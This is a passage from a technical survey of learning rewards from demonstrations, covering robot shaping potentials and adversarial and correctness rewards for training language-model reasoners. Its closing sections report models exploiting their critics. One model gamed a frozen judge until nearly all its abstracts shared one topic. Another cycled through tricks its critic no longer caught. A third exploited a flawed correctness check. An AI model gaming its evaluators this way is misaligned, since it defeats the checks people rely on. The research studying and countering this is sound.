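Wu and colleagues turn the demonstrations into a potential before reinforcement learning begins. Tim Brys and colleagues did this in 2015 with a simpler measure of similarity to the demonstrations. Wu and colleagues instead train a generative model on the demonstrated states and actions, either a normalizing flow or a GAN. The normalizing flow estimates the probability density p(s, a) of the demonstrations, and the potential is c log(p(s, a) + ε), where the small number ε keeps the logarithm finite. With the GAN, the potential is c times the discriminator's output. The discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from the generator's samples, not from the agent's behaviour, so it can stay fixed while the agent trains.

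Both potentials depend on the action as well as the state, so the usual guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy no longer holds. The shaping rewards still telescope, but they leave −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the policy's first action. The value of each action therefore falls by that action's own potential.

Suppose the demonstrator had taken the shortcut, and the potential at the start is 0.5 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour. Shaping subtracts the potential from each action's value, which leaves 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the shortcut and 0.729 for the detour. An agent that picks the higher shaped value would then take the detour, even though the demonstrator took the better route. Wu and colleagues therefore add the potential back when the agent chooses an action, which restores 0.9 and 0.729. Early in training, when all learned values are near zero, the added potential also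 leads the agent to try the demonstrated action.

They tested this on a simulated Fetch arm that had to insert a peg or move an object, with a reward of 0 on success and −1 at all other steps. Agents with a flow potential learned both tasks in all five runs, and agents with a GAN potential did so in four. TD3, the same learning algorithm without demonstrations, never found the goal, and behavioural cloning worked only from some starting positions.

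In a simpler version of peg insertion, Wu and colleagues supplied demonstrations that lifted the peg too high and pushed it away from the best path. Shaping with either potential still led to the optimal policy. Adding a behavioural cloning term to TD3's objective instead worked well when the reinforcement learning objective had a relative weight of 0.01, but converged to a worse policy at 0.0001. GAIL also failed, but it did so with good demonstrations too, so its failure here is weak evidence about the effect of imperfect ones.

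On a real Franka arm, an agent with the GAN potential found a good policy after about 200 episodes, and then its performance fell. The agent straightened the peg's path to save time, and the peg hit the holder more often. The potential could not prevent this, since it leaves the agent free to abandon any demonstrated behavior that the task reward doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for contact to the task reward.

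### Following one demonstration step by step

D-Shape needs only the states from a single demonstration, not the actions. At time t, the agent receives its own state and the demonstration's next state, which serves as a temporary goal. The shaping potential is the negative distance between these two states. The agent also learns again from its past steps, using states it reached as goals in place of the demonstrated ones, as in hindsight experience replay.

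Wang and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal policy. The temporary goal becomes part of the state, so the potential depends only on the state. The task reward ignores the temporary goal, so the best action in a cell is the same whichever goal the agent sees. A bad demonstration can therefore slow learning without changing the optimal policy.

The D-Shape experiments used empty grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 cells, and 30 training runs. The agent started in one corner and received −1 per step until it reached the opposite corner. One demonstration was optimal. The other three ended 2, 4 or 6 steps from the goal in the two smaller grids, and 4, 8 or 12 steps from it in the largest. With the optimal demonstration, D-Shape learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and three other methods that used the demonstration. It also reached the optimal return with every flawed demonstration.

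One method compared with D-Shape added the negative distance to the demonstrated state directly to the task reward. It learned more slowly than D-Shape, but with a suitable weight it also reached the optimum with every demonstration. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight to 25, its return moved away from the optimum. An additive reward can therefore be harmless, but its weight has to be tuned. The test was also mild, because even the worst demonstration led most of the way to the goal.

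Most of D-Shape's gain in speed came from the potential, and the rest came from relearning from past steps. Showing the agent the demonstrated states without either did no better than Q-learning.

### Demonstrations from a different task

Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022) use demonstrations of a task that is similar to the target task but not the same, such as inserting a peg into a hole of another shape (*Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*). Imitating these demonstrations exactly may never complete the target task, but they still show roughly where the agent should go.

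CRSfD estimates the value of each demonstrated state in the old task and uses it as the potential in the new one. To keep the agent near the demonstrations, it trains the potential towards 0 in states sampled at random from the rest of the space, where a neural network's output would otherwise be arbitrary. It also gives the new task a higher discount factor than the old one for the same purpose.

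In the corridor, with the optimal values as potentials and a discount factor of 0.9, a step from cell 1 to cell 2 earned a shaping reward of 0. With the new task's higher factor of 0.95, the same step earns 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.045. Every step along the demonstration earns a small positive reward, while a step from cell 1 to a state with potential 0 earns −0.81. The agent uses 0.95 throughout training, so the shaping theorem still applies to the new task.

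Guo and colleagues collected 40 demonstrations of 50 steps each with a hole shaped like the digit 0, then trained agents on holes shaped like 1, 2, 3 and 4. Over five runs, CRSfD did best on all four. GAIL and POfD failed most of the time, although POfD also received the new task's reward. CRSfD also beat the kind of potential used by Wu and colleagues, so its advantage does not come only from using a potential instead of a bonus. Removing either adjustment slowed learning.

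The strongest competing method put the demonstrations into the memory the agent learns from. It did about as well as CRSfD when the new task closely resembled the old one, but fell behind as the hole's shape and position changed more. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a potential from the old task would be useless if the new task were different enough.

### Five demonstrations on a real robot

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learn a potential from five videos per task. Their method, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects and expresses their positions relative to an object, so a new camera angle or a differently coloured box has little effect on them. A language model writes the potential as a short program, and a numerical search sets the program's constants. The program scores well if it recognises the stages of the task, the potential rises during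 each demonstration, and few demonstrated steps earn a negative shaping reward.

Xu and colleagues point out that in long tasks, a late mistake can cancel the shaping reward for earlier progress. If the arm lifts an object and drops it just before the goal, the potential falls back, and the shaping rewards add up to about what the arm would have received for never touching the object. FLORA therefore adds a second potential that depends only on the highest potential level reached so far in the episode, so the reward for earlier progress remains after a mistake.

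The optimal policy provably stays the same if the record is treated as part of the state, but the rule about terminal states still applies. If the second potential drops to zero when an episode ends, the agent loses the bonus, and a dropped object again adds nothing to the total reward. If the potential doesn't drop to zero, the agent keeps some of the bonus for partial success, but the guarantee no longer holds. The record can delay the loss of the bonus, which may help learning, but can't prevent it without breaking the guarantee.

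The table gives successes in 20 attempts on a real Franka arm after 20, 40 and 60 minutes of training. ReWiND is a reward model trained on the same demonstrations and a large collection of robot recordings. The policies also started from demonstrations, 20 for the light bulb and 5 for each of the other tasks.

| Task | Sparse reward only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
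| Insert a peg | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

Xu and colleagues then reused the box reward without retraining it. After 30 minutes, new agents succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the box shifted by 10 centimetres, 15 with a different camera angle, and 18 and 17 with two unfamiliar boxes. Agents using ReWiND's reward succeeded in 0, 2, 0 and 0 attempts respectively. Because FLORA and ReWiND represent the scene so differently, it is unclear from this comparison how much the potential-based form contributed.

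### When the best-fitting reward fails the task

Without a task reward, an agent has only the demonstrations to learn from, and the reward that fits them best may lead it to fail the task. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, give an example in which an agent must reach each of two places with a probability of at least 0.5. At the start it chooses between two actions, and it succeeds only if it picks the second with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.70. The candidate rewards are weighted averages of the rewards for reaching each place. Maximum-entropy IRL puts all the weight on the reward for the first place. The best policy under that reward always picks the second action and reaches the second place with a probability below 0.25, so it fails the task.

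PAGAR considers every reward that fits the demonstrations well enough and searches for a policy that does well under all of them. It does this by minimising the policy's largest regret across these rewards, where regret is the best achievable return under a reward minus the policy's own return.

Suppose one reward depends on how quickly the robot's hand reaches the shelf, and another on whether the cup gets there. Both fit the operator's recordings, but the first fits slightly better. The table gives invented returns for two policies.

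| Policy | Hand reward (best possible 10) | Cup reward (best possible 9) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush to the shelf without the cup | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Carry the cup to the shelf | 9 | 8 | 1 |

An agent trained only on the reward that better fits the demonstrations leaves the cup behind. PAGAR selects the policy that carries the cup, without information about which reward is correct.

In practice, PAGAR trains two policies and a reward together:

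1. Train a second policy, the antagonist, to do as well as possible on the current reward.
2. Train the main policy, the protagonist, on the same reward, using data from both.
3. Change the reward to widen the antagonist's lead, with a penalty if the reward no longer fits the demonstrations well enough. Then return to step 1.

Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy succeeds if at least one candidate reward separates successful from failing policies by a wide enough margin, and if some policy comes close to the best return under every candidate, including the misleading ones. No such policy exists if the candidates include both a reward and its exact opposite. The designer also has to decide how well a reward must fit the demonstrations to be a candidate. If the threshold is too strict, only the misleading reward may remain, and if it is too loose, there may be no policy that does well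 under all the candidates. Choosing it properly requires some knowledge of the task, which the agent doesn't have.

In two maze tasks with 10 demonstrations each, PAGAR reached high returns in fewer steps than GAIL and a regularised version of GAIL. It also did better when the demonstrations came from a maze with one wall to cross and the agent trained in mazes with two or three. On HalfCheetah it needed half as many iterations. These results show that PAGAR learns faster, but the cause could be something other than avoiding a misleading reward, such as the additional data from the antagonist. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later paper on PAGAR, describes the general idea as aligning the policy with the task rather than with the data.

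### When matching the demonstrations is enough

In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) provide evidence that an agent can sometimes do without a task reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter robot policy, which takes camera images and a written instruction as input, to put objects on a plate in a simulator. A stronger teacher policy supplied 1,280 trajectories at the start and nothing afterwards. The discriminator compared only the positions of the arm's eight joints, one moment at a time, and the student trained on AIRL's conversion of the discriminator's output D into a reward, log D − log(1 − D).

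The table gives success rates over 256 test episodes. The second column counts an episode as a success if the object was on the plate at any point, and the third only if it was there at the end.

| Policy | Success at any point | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Student before TAD | 26.2% | 20.3% |
| TAD, 150 rounds | 68.8% | 46.5% |
| TAD, 280 rounds | 66.4% | 44.1% |
| TAD, 300 rounds, task reward added after round 150 | 69.5% | 46.5% |
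| TAD, 300 rounds, four policy passes per round after round 150 | 76.6% | 58.6% |
| Student with continuous scoring by the teacher | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Teacher | 93.8% | 77.3% |

The best TAD run used no task reward, but this doesn't show that a task reward would have been useless. The run with a task reward gave it a weight of only 0.05 and made one policy pass over each round's data. No run combined a task reward with four passes. The task-reward run's success rate was within about 3 percentage points of the other single-pass results, a difference within the sampling error of 256 episodes. Zhu and Wang also tested only one task and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. They didn't compare TAD with behavioural cloning on the same teacher trajectories, a simpler way to use them.

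The teacher had itself been trained by reinforcement learning, presumably with a reward for success, so its behaviour would have carried information about the task to the student. Imitation should also work best in this situation, because a student that matches the occupancy measure of a good demonstrator of the same task also matches its return. In the detour example, perfect imitation returns 0.729, which is 81% of the best possible return. Whether the remaining 19% justifies building a success sensor depends on the application. When the demonstrations come from a different task, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, even perfect imitation may fail.

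The occupancy argument also requires the discriminator's input to include everything the task reward depends on. TAD's discriminator receives no information about the object or the plate, so its reward works only to the extent that moving the arm as the teacher does also tends to move the object as the teacher does. In one test episode, the student put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and removed it. Joint positions alone may not distinguish an arm that has just released an object from one that is about to grasp it again. A sensor on the plate would register the difference, although the small task reward in Zhu and Wang's experiment did not raise the final success rate.

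## Adversarial and correctness rewards for language-model reasoning

A language model solving a maths problem faces much the same problem as the robot arm with its cup sensor. The state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next token, a word or part of a word, and adding it to the text gives the next state. The extrinsic reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

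Most of the methods in this section train the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16. GRPO then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer is wrong, a correctness reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from that question. A reward learned from expert text might still score some wrong answers higher than others, or show which steps led to the wrong answers.

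### Every prefix has one predecessor

Fu and colleagues' recovery theorem does not apply to text. Two of its conditions are easy to meet, since adding a token has a deterministic outcome and a correctness reward depends only on the finished text, but the linking condition fails. Links join states that share a predecessor. A text's only predecessor is the same text without its last token, so links connect only texts that differ in their last token, never texts of different lengths. Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward is not unique unless links connect all the states. AIRL therefore cannot recover an expert's step-by-step reward from text, though this is an inference from these theorems.

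Suppose a model has to calculate 3 × 4 + 5, writing down the product first and then the sum. The true reward is 1 for a correct final answer, without discounting. Now add 5 to the reward for the wrong product "7", and subtract 5 from the reward for every text that continues it by one token. Every complete answer keeps the same total reward, so a maximum-entropy expert writes the same texts under both rewards. But anyone who used the altered reward to check single steps would give the wrong product the highest score.

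The expert's choices determine the total reward of each complete answer, up to a constant for each question, because the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(total reward). This is enough to rank finished answers to the same question. The reward also doesn't need to transfer to new dynamics, since adding a token always works the same way.

An unrestricted f avoids the ambiguity because it doesn't separate reward from shaping. Its value falls at steps the expert would have been unlikely to take. The methods below either score steps without AIRL's split into a reward term g and a shaping term h, or give the whole answer a single score.

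### Learning from expert text alone

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the language-model form of behavioural cloning, raises the probability of each token in the expert's texts. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, show that it also yields a dense reward. They start from IQ-Learn, a 2021 method that learns a Q-function from demonstrations. Without discounting or an extra penalty on the reward, its objective for one expert text is

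Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀).

A finished text has a value of 0, so regrouping the values gives

Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] = Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

which is the SFT objective. The log-probability of each token is therefore a reward plus potential-based shaping, like AIRL's f at convergence.

This reward is of little use on its own. With a matching entropy bonus, the best policy under it is the SFT model itself. Without the bonus, termination bias makes it best to write very little, because log-probabilities are never positive and every extra token lowers the total. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT, so a token gets a positive reward if the second half of training made it more likely. The subtraction also removes whatever part of the expert's reward the model had already learned by the halfway point, so the result is no longer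 simply the expert's reward plus shaping.

They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, and report that further training on this reward improved on SFT in four tests of instruction following. These tests measure the quality of responses to general instructions, so they provide little evidence about mathematical reasoning. The theoretical guarantee is also loose. The true reward increases by at least the gain in the learned reward minus 2H times the largest error per token, where H is the length of the text in tokens. For a text of 500 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token could cancel a gain of 10.

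In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) present RARO, a method that uses only the expert's answers and lets the model find its own reasoning.

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A critic compares this answer with the expert's, without labels. It reasons about them and outputs which one is the expert's, or "tie".
3. In the maths experiments, the critic's reward is 1 for finding the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The model's reward is 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.
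4. GRPO updates the model and the critic, which are the same network in two roles.

The critic does best by outputting "tie" whenever its chance of identifying the expert's answer is below 55%. If the two answers are equally good, the model then gets a constant reward of 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 with equal probability.

The table shows percentage accuracy on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of general maths problems. "Correctness" means GRPO with the extrinsic reward.

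| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO clearly beats SFT but scores 3 to 10 points below training on correctness. It also needed more training steps on Countdown, and each step took 15% longer there and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO's rewards may explain part of the gap in scores, since a correct answer identical to the expert's earns about 0.6, while a wrong answer that the critic mistakes for the expert's earns 1.

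When a problem has one right answer, comparing the model's answer with the expert's is nearly the same as checking correctness. Poetry is therefore a better test of learning without a correctness check. With GPT-5 as judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's poem was preferred to the human poet's in 25% of cases after RARO and 5.9% after SFT.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) matched the accuracy of training with a correctness reward, with a method called RAL. A separate judge receives the question and one answer, without the reasoning. It estimates the probability that the answer comes from the reference set, which is the model's reward. Like GAIL's discriminator, the judge trains on both reference answers and the model's current answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent on multiplying four-digit numbers, on a version of Countdown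 in which the model edits a program, and on working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Correctness | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Correctness × judge's score | 92.5 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
| RAL, smaller judge | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

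The smaller judges have 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones 4, 32 and 32 billion. On the first two tasks, RAL's lead over the correctness reward is within the margin of error. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the competing models, and took each model's best score on the held-out questions. RAL's lead on molecular formulas is too large to be due to chance, but plain SFT did much better than both methods on that task.

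They suggest that RAL learned molecular formulas faster because the judge can give different scores to two wrong answers. A group of answers then provides a training signal even when all of them are wrong, and they observed such signals in many more groups under RAL. The judge also gave higher scores to answers with smaller errors. This reward helps because it is graded, even though it is not dense and arrives only once, at the end.

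*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, July 2026) found no such gain. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair programs, using human repairs as demonstrations. When a discriminator's score was the only reward, the model made small, human-looking changes, but the share of programs that worked did not rise. RAL's judges were sometimes larger, but size can't fully explain the difference, because training with its 0.6-billion-parameter judge still worked fairly well for multiplication. The task may also matter, since a program can look right in many ways without working, while a numerical answer leaves hardly any room for style.

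### Adding a check on the answer

R-AIRL, from *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), changes which examples the discriminator learns to distinguish. The positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any reasoning by the model that ends in the expert's answer. The negative examples are the model's other attempts and copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues describe this as learning without a verifier, because the model's answers are checked against the expert's rather than an answer key. The two checks are equivalent when a question has one right answer and the expert is reliable.

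The discriminator scores tokens, and AIRL's conversion turns these scores into rewards. Fanconi and colleagues compared scoring only the last token (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) and every token (dense). The table shows the resulting accuracies, averaged over three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MMLU-Pro contains questions from many subjects, and MedReason contains medical exam questions.

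| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.1 | 49.7 | 70.8 |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.6 | 49.1 | 71.2 |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.1 | 46.9 | 70.6 |
| R-AIRL, dense | 64.2 | 45.6 | 71.2 |
| Correctness | 88.0 | 53.0 | 74.6 |

By the paper's count, which uses the best of the three versions each time, R-AIRL is better than SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and task. But on average, only the school maths problems show a real gain. Training on correctness gave the highest score in all nine combinations.

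The dense version did worst on two of the three tasks, and with one model its accuracy on GSM8K was 38.4%, against 85.8% for the sparse version. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of misclassified tokens. Before each GRPO update, they average the token rewards over the whole text and apply the result equally to every token, so a good step in a bad solution is penalised as much as the mistake. Their experiment therefore doesn't test the main expected advantage of a dense reward, which is that it can treat good and bad steps differently.

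Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, score whole reasoning steps and add an explicit reward for a correct final answer.

1. The model writes solutions, and a buffer collects the correct ones as references. The method also accepts existing expert solutions, but in the experiments the model wrote the references itself.
2. AIRL's discriminator learns to tell steps in the references from steps in the model's current solutions.
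3. The model trains on a weighted sum of two objectives, one with the discriminator's reward for each step and one with the reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer.

If all the references come from the current model, this discriminator's ideal reward for a partial solution is the log of the ratio between the chance of success from that point and the overall success rate. Suppose that 40% of the attempts at a question succeed, but 80% of those that begin with certain steps do. This beginning is twice as common among the references as among all attempts, so its ideal reward is log 2 = 0.693. If a mistake then lowers the chance of success to 4%, the ideal reward becomes log(0.04/0.4) = −2.303. The reward measures how promising the partial solution is, much like the success-and-failure labels in robotics, and contains no information about an expert's aims. In practice the buffer also holds solutions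 by earlier versions of the model, so the ratio is approximate.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 160,000 questions, mostly mathematical. Its average score on eight tests of maths, science and programming rose from 48.9 to 57.5, slightly above the 57.0 of GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. The score on AMC, a set of maths competition problems, rose the most, from 33.7 to 59.0. Scores on the four programming tests rose by 3 to 7 points. The main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on correctness alone, so it doesn't show how much the step rewards contributed. In a separate analysis, Jin and colleagues report that a balanced mixture of the two objectives improved both training and search.

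Damani and colleagues multiply the adversarial and correctness rewards instead of adding them. A wrong repair gets a reward of 0, and a working one gets D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. Their method, VARL, raised the share of working programs from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on correctness alone. But the model trained on correctness alone tended to rewrite the program from scratch, despite instructions not to, while VARL's changes were about as small as a human's.

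Multiplying the two rewards avoids having to choose a weight between them, but it makes the sign of the adversarial reward matter. With log D in place of D, a correct answer would earn a negative reward and a wrong answer would earn 0, so the model would maximize its reward by answering wrongly. Damani and colleagues use D itself because it always lies between 0 and 1.

### Choosing among answers and finding mistakes

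A learned reward can also improve results without further training of the model. Fanconi and colleagues had each model write 16 solutions and picked the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random pick in 26 of 27 cases. The model that dense training had damaged gained the most, 17.4 points, but its rise from 38.4% to 55.7% still left it far below what the sparse version achieved with one attempt. The gains on MMLU-Pro were more useful, with one model rising from 53.5% to 62.2%. With many solutions to choose from, a simple majority vote matched the learned reward, and a vote weighted by the reward did best overall.

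The scorers also worked for other models and subjects. Fanconi and colleagues used scorers from two models, each trained on one of the three tasks, to rank a third model's solutions. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations. Selection requires only a correct ranking of complete solutions, and demonstrations determine that ranking even though prefixes aren't linked.

RARO's critic selects an answer by tournament, comparing two at a time and advancing the winner to the next round. With 16 answers per problem, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. That is higher than the 66.2% the correctness-trained model reached with one answer, but that model also improves with more attempts. At least one of its 16 answers was correct for 76.9% of the problems.

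AIRL-S uses its step rewards to guide the search during generation, dropping unpromising partial solutions. It rates a finished solution by its lowest-scoring step, which makes sense if each score reflects the chance of success, since one serious mistake should make a solution fail. This rating would not work with the altered reward for 3 × 4 + 5, because the lowest score falls on the token after the mistake, even if that token corrects it. Jin and colleagues report that their scorer outperformed others trained on labelled steps.

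The dense reward is most clearly useful for finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K solutions, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. With dense scoring, this drop was within one token of the mistake in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. Their best result, 86.1%, comes from the interval version and counts any drop within seven tokens of the mistake, which would happen 56% of the time by chance.

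Even the stronger result comes from a favourable test, because the discriminator had trained on similar mistakes, made by flipping operators and altering numbers. Real mistakes are often steps that look sensible but lead in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues show one example of their SFT reward dropping at a wrong number in an overtime pay calculation, but they had also inserted that mistake themselves.

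### Critics that reward style

A discriminator that compares expert text with model text can succeed by recognising the author's habits. Fanconi and colleagues measured this effect on a 3-billion-parameter model. When the discriminator's labels only separated expert text from model text, the correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18, and accuracy on GSM8K after training was 31%. Also labelling model solutions as positive when their answers matched the expert's raised the correlation to 0.47 and accuracy to 56%. Adding expert solutions with deliberate mistakes raised the correlation to 0.54 and lowered the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, but hardly changed accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy from training therefore came from checking the answers.

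Damani and colleagues limit the discriminator's input. For repairs, they remove the model's reasoning, which the human examples lack, and for stories, they replace the text with a short description. This keeps the discriminator from relying on word choice and length, but someone has to decide which features matter.

Freezing the critic doesn't stop the model from exploiting it. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts of research papers, with a fixed language model as the judge. The judge was given a real abstract for comparison and told that the real ones were biomedical. The reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When the judge was trained alongside the model, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied.

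A critic that keeps learning can also forget how to detect earlier tricks. In RARO, the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to each once the critic could no longer detect it. Cai and colleagues therefore draw half of the critic's training examples from the model's past answers. Without this buffer, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. The critic must also reason before it decides. Without that reasoning, it output "tie" every time, and accuracy was 35.9%.

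RAL instead keeps the judge from becoming too strong by skipping its updates while its accuracy is above a threshold, so that the model's answers can still earn different rewards. For its hardest task, writing abstracts for grant proposals from the title alone, RAL also kept old answers and changed the judge's weights gradually. Scientists comparing a real abstract with a generated one picked the wrong one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Five language models given the same task were wrong 35% of the time. This shows only that the abstracts look real. The model had no research results to work from, so any preliminary findings in its abstracts were invented.

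A correctness reward can also fail if the check has a loophole. Damani and colleagues tested this on a version of Countdown with a deliberately flawed check. The model trained on that check alone learned to exploit the flaw. When they multiplied the same reward by the discriminator's score, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the model rarely exploited the flaw, because solutions that did so didn't resemble the demonstrations.
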